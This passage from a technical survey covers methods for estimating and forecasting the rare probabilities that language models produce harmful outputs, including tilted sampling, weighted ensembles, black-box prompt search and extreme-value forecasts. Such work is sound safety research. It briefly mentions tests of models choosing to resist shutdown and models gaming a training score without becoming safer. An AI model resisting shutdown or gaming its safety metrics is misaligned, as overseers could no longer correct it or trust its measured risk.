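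### What a poor signal costs

A poor signal makes individual runs less accurate. With many partial answers, each round of copying adds approximately this amount to the variance, before dividing by N:

$$C_k = \sum_b \frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b + V_b)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that a partial answer from the model falls in group b, and $\alpha_b$ is the group's share of the places. $V_b$ measures how much the chance of ending in harm varies within the group, and $U_b$ measures how much the next stretch of text will change that chance. A good signal groups partial answers with similar chances of ending in harm, which keeps $V_b$ small. If a partial answer with a 50% chance of ending in harm shares a group with hundreds of harmless ones, step 4 may discard it. The method beats direct sampling only if the total variance is below Q(1 − Q), the variance of a single direct draw.

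The first few words rarely contain anything for the judge to score, so Liu and colleagues begin by using clusters of the model's internal states as the signal and later switch to the judge's score for the text so far. They tested this on the small story-writing model, with 14,336 samples per run and a true probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for a toxic story. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means that direct sampling would need twice as many samples. The figures for direct sampling and the efficiencies of the last two methods are calculated from the same data.

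| Method | Standard deviation across runs | Runs that found no toxic story | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, internal states then score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.2 |
| Importance sampling from a less safe version | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 0.62 |
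| Twisted SMC, which trains functions to steer partial answers | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 0.47 |

With the judge's score alone, 97% of the finished stories were toxic, yet the estimate was less precise than the one from direct sampling. Many of those stories were presumably continued from copies of the same few beginnings, so they provided little independent evidence.

The best signal was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was still 1.6 times the true probability. Liu and colleagues tried many internal layers and switching points, so a signal that did well on this prompt may do worse on another. They report that the average estimates from the three best signals were within 5% of the true value. But that value is itself an estimate from about a million direct samples, of which only 13 were toxic, so it has a standard error of 28%.

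On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the weighted ensemble's average estimates for the three harmful requests in the earlier comparison were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. The errors of importance sampling were two to five times as large. Direct sampling is a tougher competitor:

| Category | Risk | Standard deviation, weighted ensemble | Standard deviation, direct sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
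| Disinformation | 2.59% | 20% of the risk | 19% of the risk |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 20% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 27% | 62% |

The weighted ensemble was clearly better only for the rarest of the three, which is where a tester would want the improvement. But the standard deviations are rough estimates, because each request had only five runs.

A clearer advantage is that the samples remain usable if the definition of harm changes, because the weighted samples still represent the deployed model's whole output. In the test with lowered toxicity thresholds, the error of importance sampling reached 58%, while one weighted ensemble stayed within 4% at every threshold and the version that used only the judge's score stayed within 15%.

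Splitting might also suit agents, whose harmful actions often take several steps. But copying an agent partway through a task also means copying its files and open programs. Liu and colleagues tested only single answers.

### Tilted sampling

Tilted sampling works with complete answers and gives each one a new probability based on a score s(x):

$$p_\lambda(x \mid c) = \frac{e^{-\lambda s(x)}\,p(x \mid c)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

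The tilt λ sets the strength and direction of the change, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative λ favors high scores. If one answer scores four points higher than another, a tilt of λ = −0.5 multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e², or about 7.4.

No one can draw from this distribution directly, because Z is a sum over all possible answers. Dorman and colleagues reach it by repeated rewriting:

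1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. The software cuts the answer at a random point, and the unmodified model writes a new ending.
3. The software accepts the new version with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})})$. If it rejects the new version, it counts the old one again.
4. After many repetitions, the software increases the tilt slightly and continues from the last answer.

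At λ = −0.5, the software accepts every version with a higher score and 13.5% of those that score four points lower. Accepting some worse versions lets the process escape dead ends. The acceptance rule contains no token probabilities because they cancel when the same model writes the new endings. If answers differ in length, the rule needs an extra factor for the ratio of lengths.

The next step is to convert the tilted samples into probabilities under the original model. Dorman and colleagues pool the samples from all K tilts, add some direct samples, which have a tilt of zero, and weight each answer by

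$$w(x) = \left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_j s(x)}}{Z(\lambda_j)}\right]^{-1}$$

where $a_j$ is the share of the pool that comes from tilt j. These are importance weights with the whole mixture as the proposal. A standard program from computational chemistry finds the unknown Z values by requiring each tilted distribution to add up to one. For this to work, neighboring tilts must produce some of the same scores. A single strong tilt would leave a gap between ordinary and extreme answers, with nothing to connect their probabilities.

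### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They sampled 100-token continuations of one opening at T = 1 and scored them mainly with the automated readability index, which uses the lengths of a text's words and sentences to estimate the reading age it requires. University-level text is unwanted behavior for this model, so a high score served as a harmless stand-in for harmful output.

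Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts in each direction and generated about 8 million continuations, roughly 7 million of which passed their checks. Each rewrite replaces half of a text on average, so this took about as many tokens as the 4.2 million direct samples they drew for comparison. The direct samples contain almost nothing rarer than one in a few million. The tilted samples include texts with properties whose probability they estimate at one in a hundred trillion (10⁻¹⁴).

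No one can check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ by counting, so Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with runs half as long. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Strongly tilted runs also tended to get stuck on one extreme text, because almost every new ending scored lower.

Testing a single query takes a modest amount of compute. The experiment used on the order of a billion tokens, which is about one second of processing at the volume Google reports for its Gemini models. But it covered only one opening and one property, and testing 10,000 queries would take 10,000 times as many tokens.

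The method fails if the score is only yes or no. When it starts from a harmless answer, nearly every new ending is also harmless, and a yes-or-no score does not show which endings are closer to harm. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a score that varies gradually instead, such as the number of words associated with unsafe text. A harmful answer in polite, ordinary language would score low, so the tilt would not favor it.

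### How a tilt differs from a temperature

If the score is the logarithm of the text's own probability, the tilt becomes a temperature for the whole text:

$$e^{-\lambda \ln p(x)}\,p(x) = p(x)^{1-\lambda}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

Dorman and colleagues' experiment with this score used tilts from −0.1 to 0.05, which correspond to whole-text temperatures from 0.91 to 1.05. Whole-text temperature is therefore one kind of tilt, which favors or penalizes improbability of every kind, whereas a tilt toward harm changes only what the judge measures.

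A model might produce a clearly written harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸ and a string of gibberish with probability 10⁻¹², which makes the gibberish one ten-thousandth as likely. A whole-text temperature of 2 raises that ratio to one hundredth, so a tester would find more gibberish relative to the harmful answer. If the judge scores the harmful answer 1 and the gibberish 0, a tilt of −5 multiplies the harmful answer's probability relative to the gibberish by 148.

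The experiment also found texts that a higher temperature would have made rarer. Many continuations with extreme readability scores repeated one syllable dozens of times, forming a very long word. Once the repetition has begun, the model assigns a high probability to each further repeat, so the text as a whole has a high probability, which heating would reduce. Tilting the sampling toward long words makes such texts more likely to appear.

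### Random queries and greedy answers

The methods above fix the query and sample the answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formalized the opposite problem. The model uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the query. If M(c) is the model's output for query c, the aim is to estimate

$$P_{c \sim D}\,[M(c) = t]$$

for a chosen token t. With harmful answers in place of one token and real traffic as D, this would be the tail rate at zero temperature, the part of the risk that cooling cannot remove.

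Wu and Hilton's test was much simpler than that. They used models with one, two and four layers, and queries made of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. The target tokens had true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with 4.3 billion queries per setting. Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times.

Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for queries that produce the target. One makes query tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through queries, replacing one token at a time. Two more methods extrapolate from ordinary queries. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts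 from different queries, producing 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,000 real ones.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives average losses, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
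| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best methods did about as badly as an estimator that is always ten times too high. These figures also overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester who needs these methods does not have. They made the adjustment because the search methods often found no query that produced a rare target and returned an estimate of zero, for which this loss is infinite.

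Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it does not require finding a failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding a query with one particular output is practically impossible. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Recombining internal states did not achieve this in practice. The method's accuracy stopped improving with more samples, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

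### Splitting internal states and the cost of an underestimate

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to the same test. They collect the model's final internal states for random queries and fit a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution. A state's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the model outputs the target when the score is above zero. The algorithm draws a population of states from the fitted distribution, discards those with the lowest scores and copies the rest. It then moves each copy at random, rejects moves that take the score below the current cutoff, and repeats these steps until enough states score above zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions of states that survive each round.

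This avoids most estimates of zero, because a continuous state can approach the target in smaller steps than text, which can change only one whole token at a time. But some extreme states may not correspond to any query. The estimate also applies to the fitted distribution rather than the real one, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

They also propose a loss that remains finite when the estimate is zero:

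$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

A larger α penalizes underestimates more. At α = 1.5, estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low have about the same loss, and at α = 2 the low estimate has almost five times the loss of the high one. The small number ε keeps the loss finite, but it also determines the loss for an estimate of zero. With the paper's value of ε at α = 2, an estimate of zero for a true rate of one in a billion has a loss of about 3,000, compared with 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low. The paper reports that varying ε over four orders of magnitude did not change the ranking of methods.

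The ranking changed with α. At α = 1.5, splitting beat the other methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined states on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombined states did best because they tend to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. An underestimate can lead a provider to release a model at too high a temperature, while an overestimate can lead it to give up variety unnecessarily. An estimator that is usually too high may therefore be better for the most serious harms, even if it is less accurate.

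### Models behind an interface

Outside testers often have only an API that accepts a prompt and returns a response. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method for this case. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a small open model. A small change in the numbers changes some of the tokens, so splitting can move gradually through the space of prompts.

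RARETRAP tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses and generates 900 new ones by making small random changes. If a new prompt's response is less severe than the least severe one kept, the software keeps the old prompt instead. It repeats this process until enough prompts reach the target severity. Eshra and colleagues measured repetition and response length, which are problems of cost rather than harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The software kept a tenth of the prompts at each of the first three levels, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

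| Model and reasoning effort | Response length | Prompts tested | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 3,700 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3,700 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1,900 | 1.3 × 10⁻² |

Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found about one 20,000-token response from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four tests on open models, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much rarer events, which they did not check.

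The probabilities are weak evidence about ordinary use because the prompts are strings of unrelated tokens. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result also depends on which small model supplies the vocabulary. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one and 0.09% with another. Researchers can use the method to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but a provider would need a realistic source of queries to predict a tail rate with it.

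*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to queries for one narrow task, grade-school math. It uses the cross-entropy method to learn which variants of the problems a model tends to get wrong, then samples those variants more often. For error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, it reports standard errors of about 1% of the rate. This works because the failures are concentrated in a small set of inputs. If the risk were spread evenly over all queries, there would be no such set to learn.

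### How the estimators compare

| Method | Access needed | Score needed | What is random | Largest model tested | Several temperatures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Responses | Yes or no | Query and answer | Production models | Yes |
| Importance sampling from a less safe version | Weights | Yes or no | Answer | Phi-4 | No, only T = 1 |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuation of partial answers; internal states for the better signal | Graded, or internal states | Answer | Llama-3.1-8B | No |
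| Tilted sampling | Continuation of partial answers | Graded | Answer | TinyStories-8M | No, only T = 1 |
| Search over queries | Weights and the probability of each query | Target token's logit | Query | Four layers | No, greedy only |
| Recombined or split internal states | Internal states and output layer | Logits | Query | Four layers | No, greedy only |
| RARETRAP | Responses | Graded | Query; also the answer for API models | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No |

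Tilted sampling needs log-probabilities only when the score is the text's own probability. RARETRAP used greedy decoding for the open models and the providers' default sampling for the other two models. When responses are sampled, RARETRAP estimates an average over both queries and responses, as a tail rate does, provided the software keeps the original response to each retained prompt instead of drawing a new one.

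The main obstacle to applying these methods to harmful content is likely to be getting a graded score. The judge used by Angell and colleagues has five scores, and a well-trained model's answers to a dangerous request would nearly all score zero. RARETRAP could not pick out the most severe tenth of 1,000 responses with the same score. Tilted sampling could not favor some of these responses over others, and a weighted ensemble would have to rely on internal states. A tester would first need a score that distinguishes firm refusals from hesitant ones, and would have to check that hesitant refusals are closer to harm.

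Tilted sampling, the weighted ensemble and RARETRAP could all run unchanged at a different temperature, but each temperature needs a new set of samples. A weighted ensemble of 1,024 answers for each of 1,000 queries at five temperatures would take about 5 million answers, a third of what direct sampling needs to estimate a single tail rate of one in a million to within 50%. But the result would cover only those 1,000 queries, which may not include the ones that account for most of the risk.

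## Forecasting from tested queries to deployment volume

A provider that has measured the risk of 1,000 queries has to predict what will happen on billions of others, some riskier than any it tested. The formula that Angell and colleagues used for unseen queries gives zero probability to any risk above the highest measured one. Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond that point. Its forecasts can be useful when extrapolating ten- to a hundredfold, but they depend heavily on assumptions about the far tail that a small test cannot check.

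### Maxima, exceedances and the three types of tail

Take the highest of n independent draws from a distribution. For most common distributions, the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of three shapes as n grows. A matching result covers exceedances, the amounts by which draws pass a high threshold u. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the limiting distribution, called the generalized Pareto distribution. For a score S, it implies

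$$P(S-u>y \mid S>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ measures how far exceedances typically spread, and the tail index ξ determines the type of tail. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

| Tail index | Type | What each tenfold increase in draws does to the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Heavy (Fréchet) | Adds more than the previous increase did |
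| ξ = 0 | Exponential (Gumbel) | Adds the same amount every time |
| ξ < 0 | Bounded (Weibull) | Adds less and less, up to a fixed limit |

The exponential type is the easiest to extrapolate, because the highest value follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of draws. Query-level risks cannot follow such a line for long, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Forecasters therefore first convert each risk p to a score without a limit, such as −ln(−ln p), which keeps rising as the risk approaches 1. A risk of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60.

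### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that these scores have an exponential tail. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the deployed traffic, and measure the risk of each.
2. Convert the risks to scores, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all queries that exceed each one. For the i-th highest, this is about i/(m + 1).
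4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, so the line gives

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The formula printed in the paper has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version with the plus sign, which is the correct one for implementing the method.

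Converting the score back to a risk p(n) gives a power law for −ln p:

$$-\ln p(n) = e^{-Q(n)} = C\,n^{-1/|a|}, \qquad C = e^{b/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −ln p by the same factor. Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest risk among n deployed queries, which they forecast as p(n).
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries with a risk above a threshold τ. It equals 1/n for the n at which p(n) = τ.
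- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once, or $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. They simulate it by drawing risks from the tested queries and, for rarer ones, from the line.

The choice of an exponential tail rests on an analogy with training. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more queries is similar to optimizing for longer, and when developers train a model with more computation, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. Extreme value theory alone does not determine which of the three types applies.

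### A worked forecast

Suppose that one tested query in 100 has a risk p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in volume divides it by 1.5.

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
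| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.81 | 45% |

The slope is a = −ln 10 / ln 1.5, or about −5.7, and b is about −19.5. With the minus sign in the printed formula, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query would be 99.7% instead of 6.5%. The printed formula would also give 99% for the one-in-1,000 query, whose measured risk is 10⁻⁴. Jones and colleagues could not have achieved the accuracy they report with that sign, so the error is presumably only in the text.

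By the same line, about one query in 2.4 billion has a risk above 50%. Averaging the risk over all queries gives a tail rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and over 90% of that rate comes from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries. A test set of 1,000 queries would contain hardly any of these.

If the model answers a million queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 74%, even though the riskiest query probably has only a few percent chance of producing one. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query reliably produced harm.

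The forecast depends heavily on the choice of score. Many other transformations also remove the limit at 1, including the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Drawing a straight line through the same two measurements on different scales gives very different results:

| Scale on which the line is straight | Risk of the one-in-a-million query |
|---|---|
| p, without a transformation | 0.04% |
| −ln(−ln p) | 6.5% |
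| ln(p/(1 − p)) | 99% |

A line can be drawn through any two measurements on any scale, so two measurements can't show which scale suits a model. To find out, a tester needs many more queries, including some far rarer than those used for the fit.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

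To measure risks far too small to measure by counting harmful outputs, they chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a key word in that sentence. The comparison method, a log-normal fit, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecasts for extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

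| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 tested queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This is probably the more important difference for a provider deciding whether a model is safe enough. The line's average error for the worst query fell from 2.0 with 100 tested queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit hardly improved.

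An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means that forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A provider that makes a single forecast cannot tell whether it is within a factor of ten or much further off.

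The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest tested risk would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. But 100 answers are too few to measure a risk much below 1%, so this result applies only to fairly common failures.

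Angell and colleagues propose using their importance sampling estimates to supply the missing measurements. Errors in these estimates would carry over to the forecast, and an overestimate for one query could place that query among the ten that determine the line.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a harmful option, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, using about 100,000 versions. The line's average error for the worst prompt was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 on the questions where no tested prompt had pushed the risk above 50%, which are the ones that need a forecast.

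The researchers list several limits. The forecast relies on ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line fits. They gave no uncertainty ranges. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, but going from 1,000 queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day requires extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million.

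### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of this forecast into three parts. The first is random noise in the ten highest scores, which affects every model in the same way apart from its scale. The second is curvature, because a real tail may bend away from the line. The third arises when deployed traffic contains a rare kind of query that the test set missed.

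The noise is large even if the tail is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate it for a line drawn through ten scores and extended to about 20 times as many queries. In the worked example, their result means that when the forecast for the worst of 20,000 queries is 0.44%, a typical error would put the true value at 4.6% or 0.007%. Part of this error is unavoidable because the highest risk among 20,000 queries is itself random.

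Noise also raises the average forecast. On a straight tail, the average forecast for 20 times as many queries as were tested is as high as the correct forecast for 56 times as many, and the average forecast for 100 times as many is as high as the correct forecast for 460 times as many. This bias may help explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes the bias on a straight tail but not the random error.

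If the test misses a kind of query that can produce harmful outputs, the forecast may underestimate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

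In a separate experiment on conversations flagged as toxic or otherwise unsafe, the direction of the forecasting error changed with the number of prompts tested. The forecasts were for a similar score, over ten times as many prompts as had been tested. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 tested prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A provider therefore cannot assume that the method's upward bias is a safety margin.

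Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its tail fits the line. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst risks. In their first attempts on real prompts, the models' replies collapsed into asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error 3.2-fold on toxic prompts, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. But the training targets the same score the forecast uses, so a model could learn to improve its score without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model with measures not used in training.

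### Temperature as extra volume

A forecast made at T = 1 does not apply directly to another temperature. A simple conversion follows from combining the line with the power law for rare outputs, but no one appears to have tested it.

Assume that a query with risk p at T = 1 has a risk of $p^{1/T}$ at temperature T. Its score is then

$$\psi_T = -\ln\left(-\frac{\ln p}{T}\right) = \psi_1 + \ln T$$

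Changing the temperature moves every score by the same amount, ln T. The line keeps its slope and shifts sideways, so the score exceeded by one query in n becomes

$$Q_T(n) = Q_1(n) + \ln T = Q_1\left(n\,T^{|a|}\right)$$

Raising the temperature from 1 to T therefore has the same effect on the worst query as multiplying the number of queries by $T^{|a|}$. In the worked example, |a| is about 5.7, so raising T to 1.2 is equivalent to running 2.8 times as many queries.

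The same factor, $T^{|a|}$, applies to the other two forecasts. The share of queries above any risk level on the line grows by this factor, and so does the tail rate, as long as nearly all of it comes from queries on the line.

| T | Equivalent volume | Risk of the one-in-a-million query | Tail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.13 times | 2.0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.0 | 1 | 6.5% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 | 2.8 times | 10% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
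| 1.3 | 4.4 times | 12% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3 increases the tail rate about 34-fold. Over the same range, a query with a risk of 10⁻⁶ at T = 1 would become about 9,000 times as risky. The tail rate is an average, and it grows much less because most of it comes from queries with risks of around 0.1% to 1%, which increase by a smaller factor.

The slope determines how much temperature matters. The line is very steep if all queries carry nearly the same risk, because more volume hardly changes how risky the worst query is. A small rise in temperature is then equivalent to a huge increase in volume. If a few queries are far riskier than the rest, the line is shallow and temperature matters less. For example, with |a| = 2, sampling at T = 1.2 is equivalent to only 1.44 times the volume.

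Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. Even with the most efficient method and a perfectly straight tail, the standard error is about a third of the slope. For a slope of 5.7, one standard error either way puts the volume equivalent of T = 1.2 between a factor of two and a factor of four.

Lowering the temperature also makes a given forecasting error larger. Dividing every ln p by T divides the error in ln p by T as well, so a forecast that is ten times too low at T = 1 would be about 27 times too low at T = 0.7.

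### Where the conversion fails

The assumed law is accurate only for small risks. If a harmful answer has a probability of 90% and the only alternative is a safe answer, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowers the harmful answer's probability to 86%, but the conversion gives 92%. The conversion also implies that every risk below 1 falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero, when queries with a harmful greedy answer would still produce harmful answers. A provider should measure those queries separately and leave them out of the conversion.

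Queries with equal risks at T = 1 can also respond differently to temperature. Raising the temperature increases a query's risk more than the law predicts if the risk is spread over many tokens, and perhaps less if the harmful answer consists of many ordinary words. The scores would then shift by different amounts, which could change the slope.

At high temperatures, the conversion relies on queries outside the range the line is meant to describe. In the worked example, the queries that contribute most to the tail rate are about one in 16,000 at T = 1 and would be about one in 300 at T = 2. Junk tokens and truncation would add to the error.

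A researcher could test the conversion cheaply on an open model by measuring only the first token of each answer. The steps would be:

1. Collect at least 100,000 realistic queries and a fixed list of unwanted first tokens.
2. Run the model once on each query and save the logits. They give the exact probability of an unwanted token at every temperature, without any sampling.
3. Set aside queries for which an unwanted token is the most likely one.
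4. Fit the line separately at T = 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.2 and 1.3, with truncation turned off.
5. Check whether the slopes match and whether the scores shift by ln T, which is −0.36 at T = 0.7 and +0.18 at T = 1.2.
6. At T = 1.2, compare the highest risk in many random groups of 10,000 queries with the highest at T = 1 in groups larger by the factor $T^{|a|}$.

The law needs a second test on whole answers, because temperature acts at every token. For a query with a risk of 10⁻³ at T = 1, the law predicts 3.2 × 10⁻³ at T = 1.2. Sampling 100,000 answers at each setting would give about 100 and 316 harmful ones, a difference much larger than sampling noise. Repeating this on a few hundred queries would show whether their scores shift together. If they do not, the provider would have to fit a separate line at each temperature.

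### Why tail shapes are hard to estimate

The approach assumes a tail index of zero on the chosen scale. Zhou tested how reliably researchers can estimate this index for language models, using four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion for toxicity.

The question was whether two models that look equally toxic by ordinary measures can have different tail indices. Zhou set five conditions for comparing a pair, before running the full experiment:

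1. The average scores of the two models are practically equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenths are practically equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution.
5. The estimated index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction.

A pair that meets these conditions counts as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. No pair counted as different, but the analysis produced three misleading results.

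The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left only 100 scores above the threshold. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the data passed the test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

Another problem came from the upper limit on the scores. Detoxify gives probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many clearly toxic texts score just below that. On this scale, the index appeared to be between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but at a higher threshold one model's estimate was −1.01, which would mean a hard limit. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the estimates at the higher threshold were between −0.18 and 0 for all four models.

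The last false result came from the choice of threshold. Zhou tried five thresholds, and at one of them a pair seemed to differ by 0.139, with intervals that did not overlap. The pair failed the fifth condition because the estimates changed too much at neighboring thresholds. Reporting only the one threshold would have given a positive finding.

These results do not show that the models' tails have the same shape. Only one of the six pairs had averages similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the cutoff. In simulations, the rules detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Zhou also chose the final threshold after seeing the data. The study measured the toxicity of single answers, not the risk of each query, so its near-zero indices do not confirm the exponential tail that Jones and colleagues assume.

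Its formula for precision is still relevant. With n scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For ten scores and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is about 0.32. The next table shows how errors of this size affect the worked example when the slope at the one-in-1,000 query is held fixed.

| Tail index on the −ln(−ln p) scale | Risk of the one-in-a-million query |
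|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4% |
| −0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 86% |

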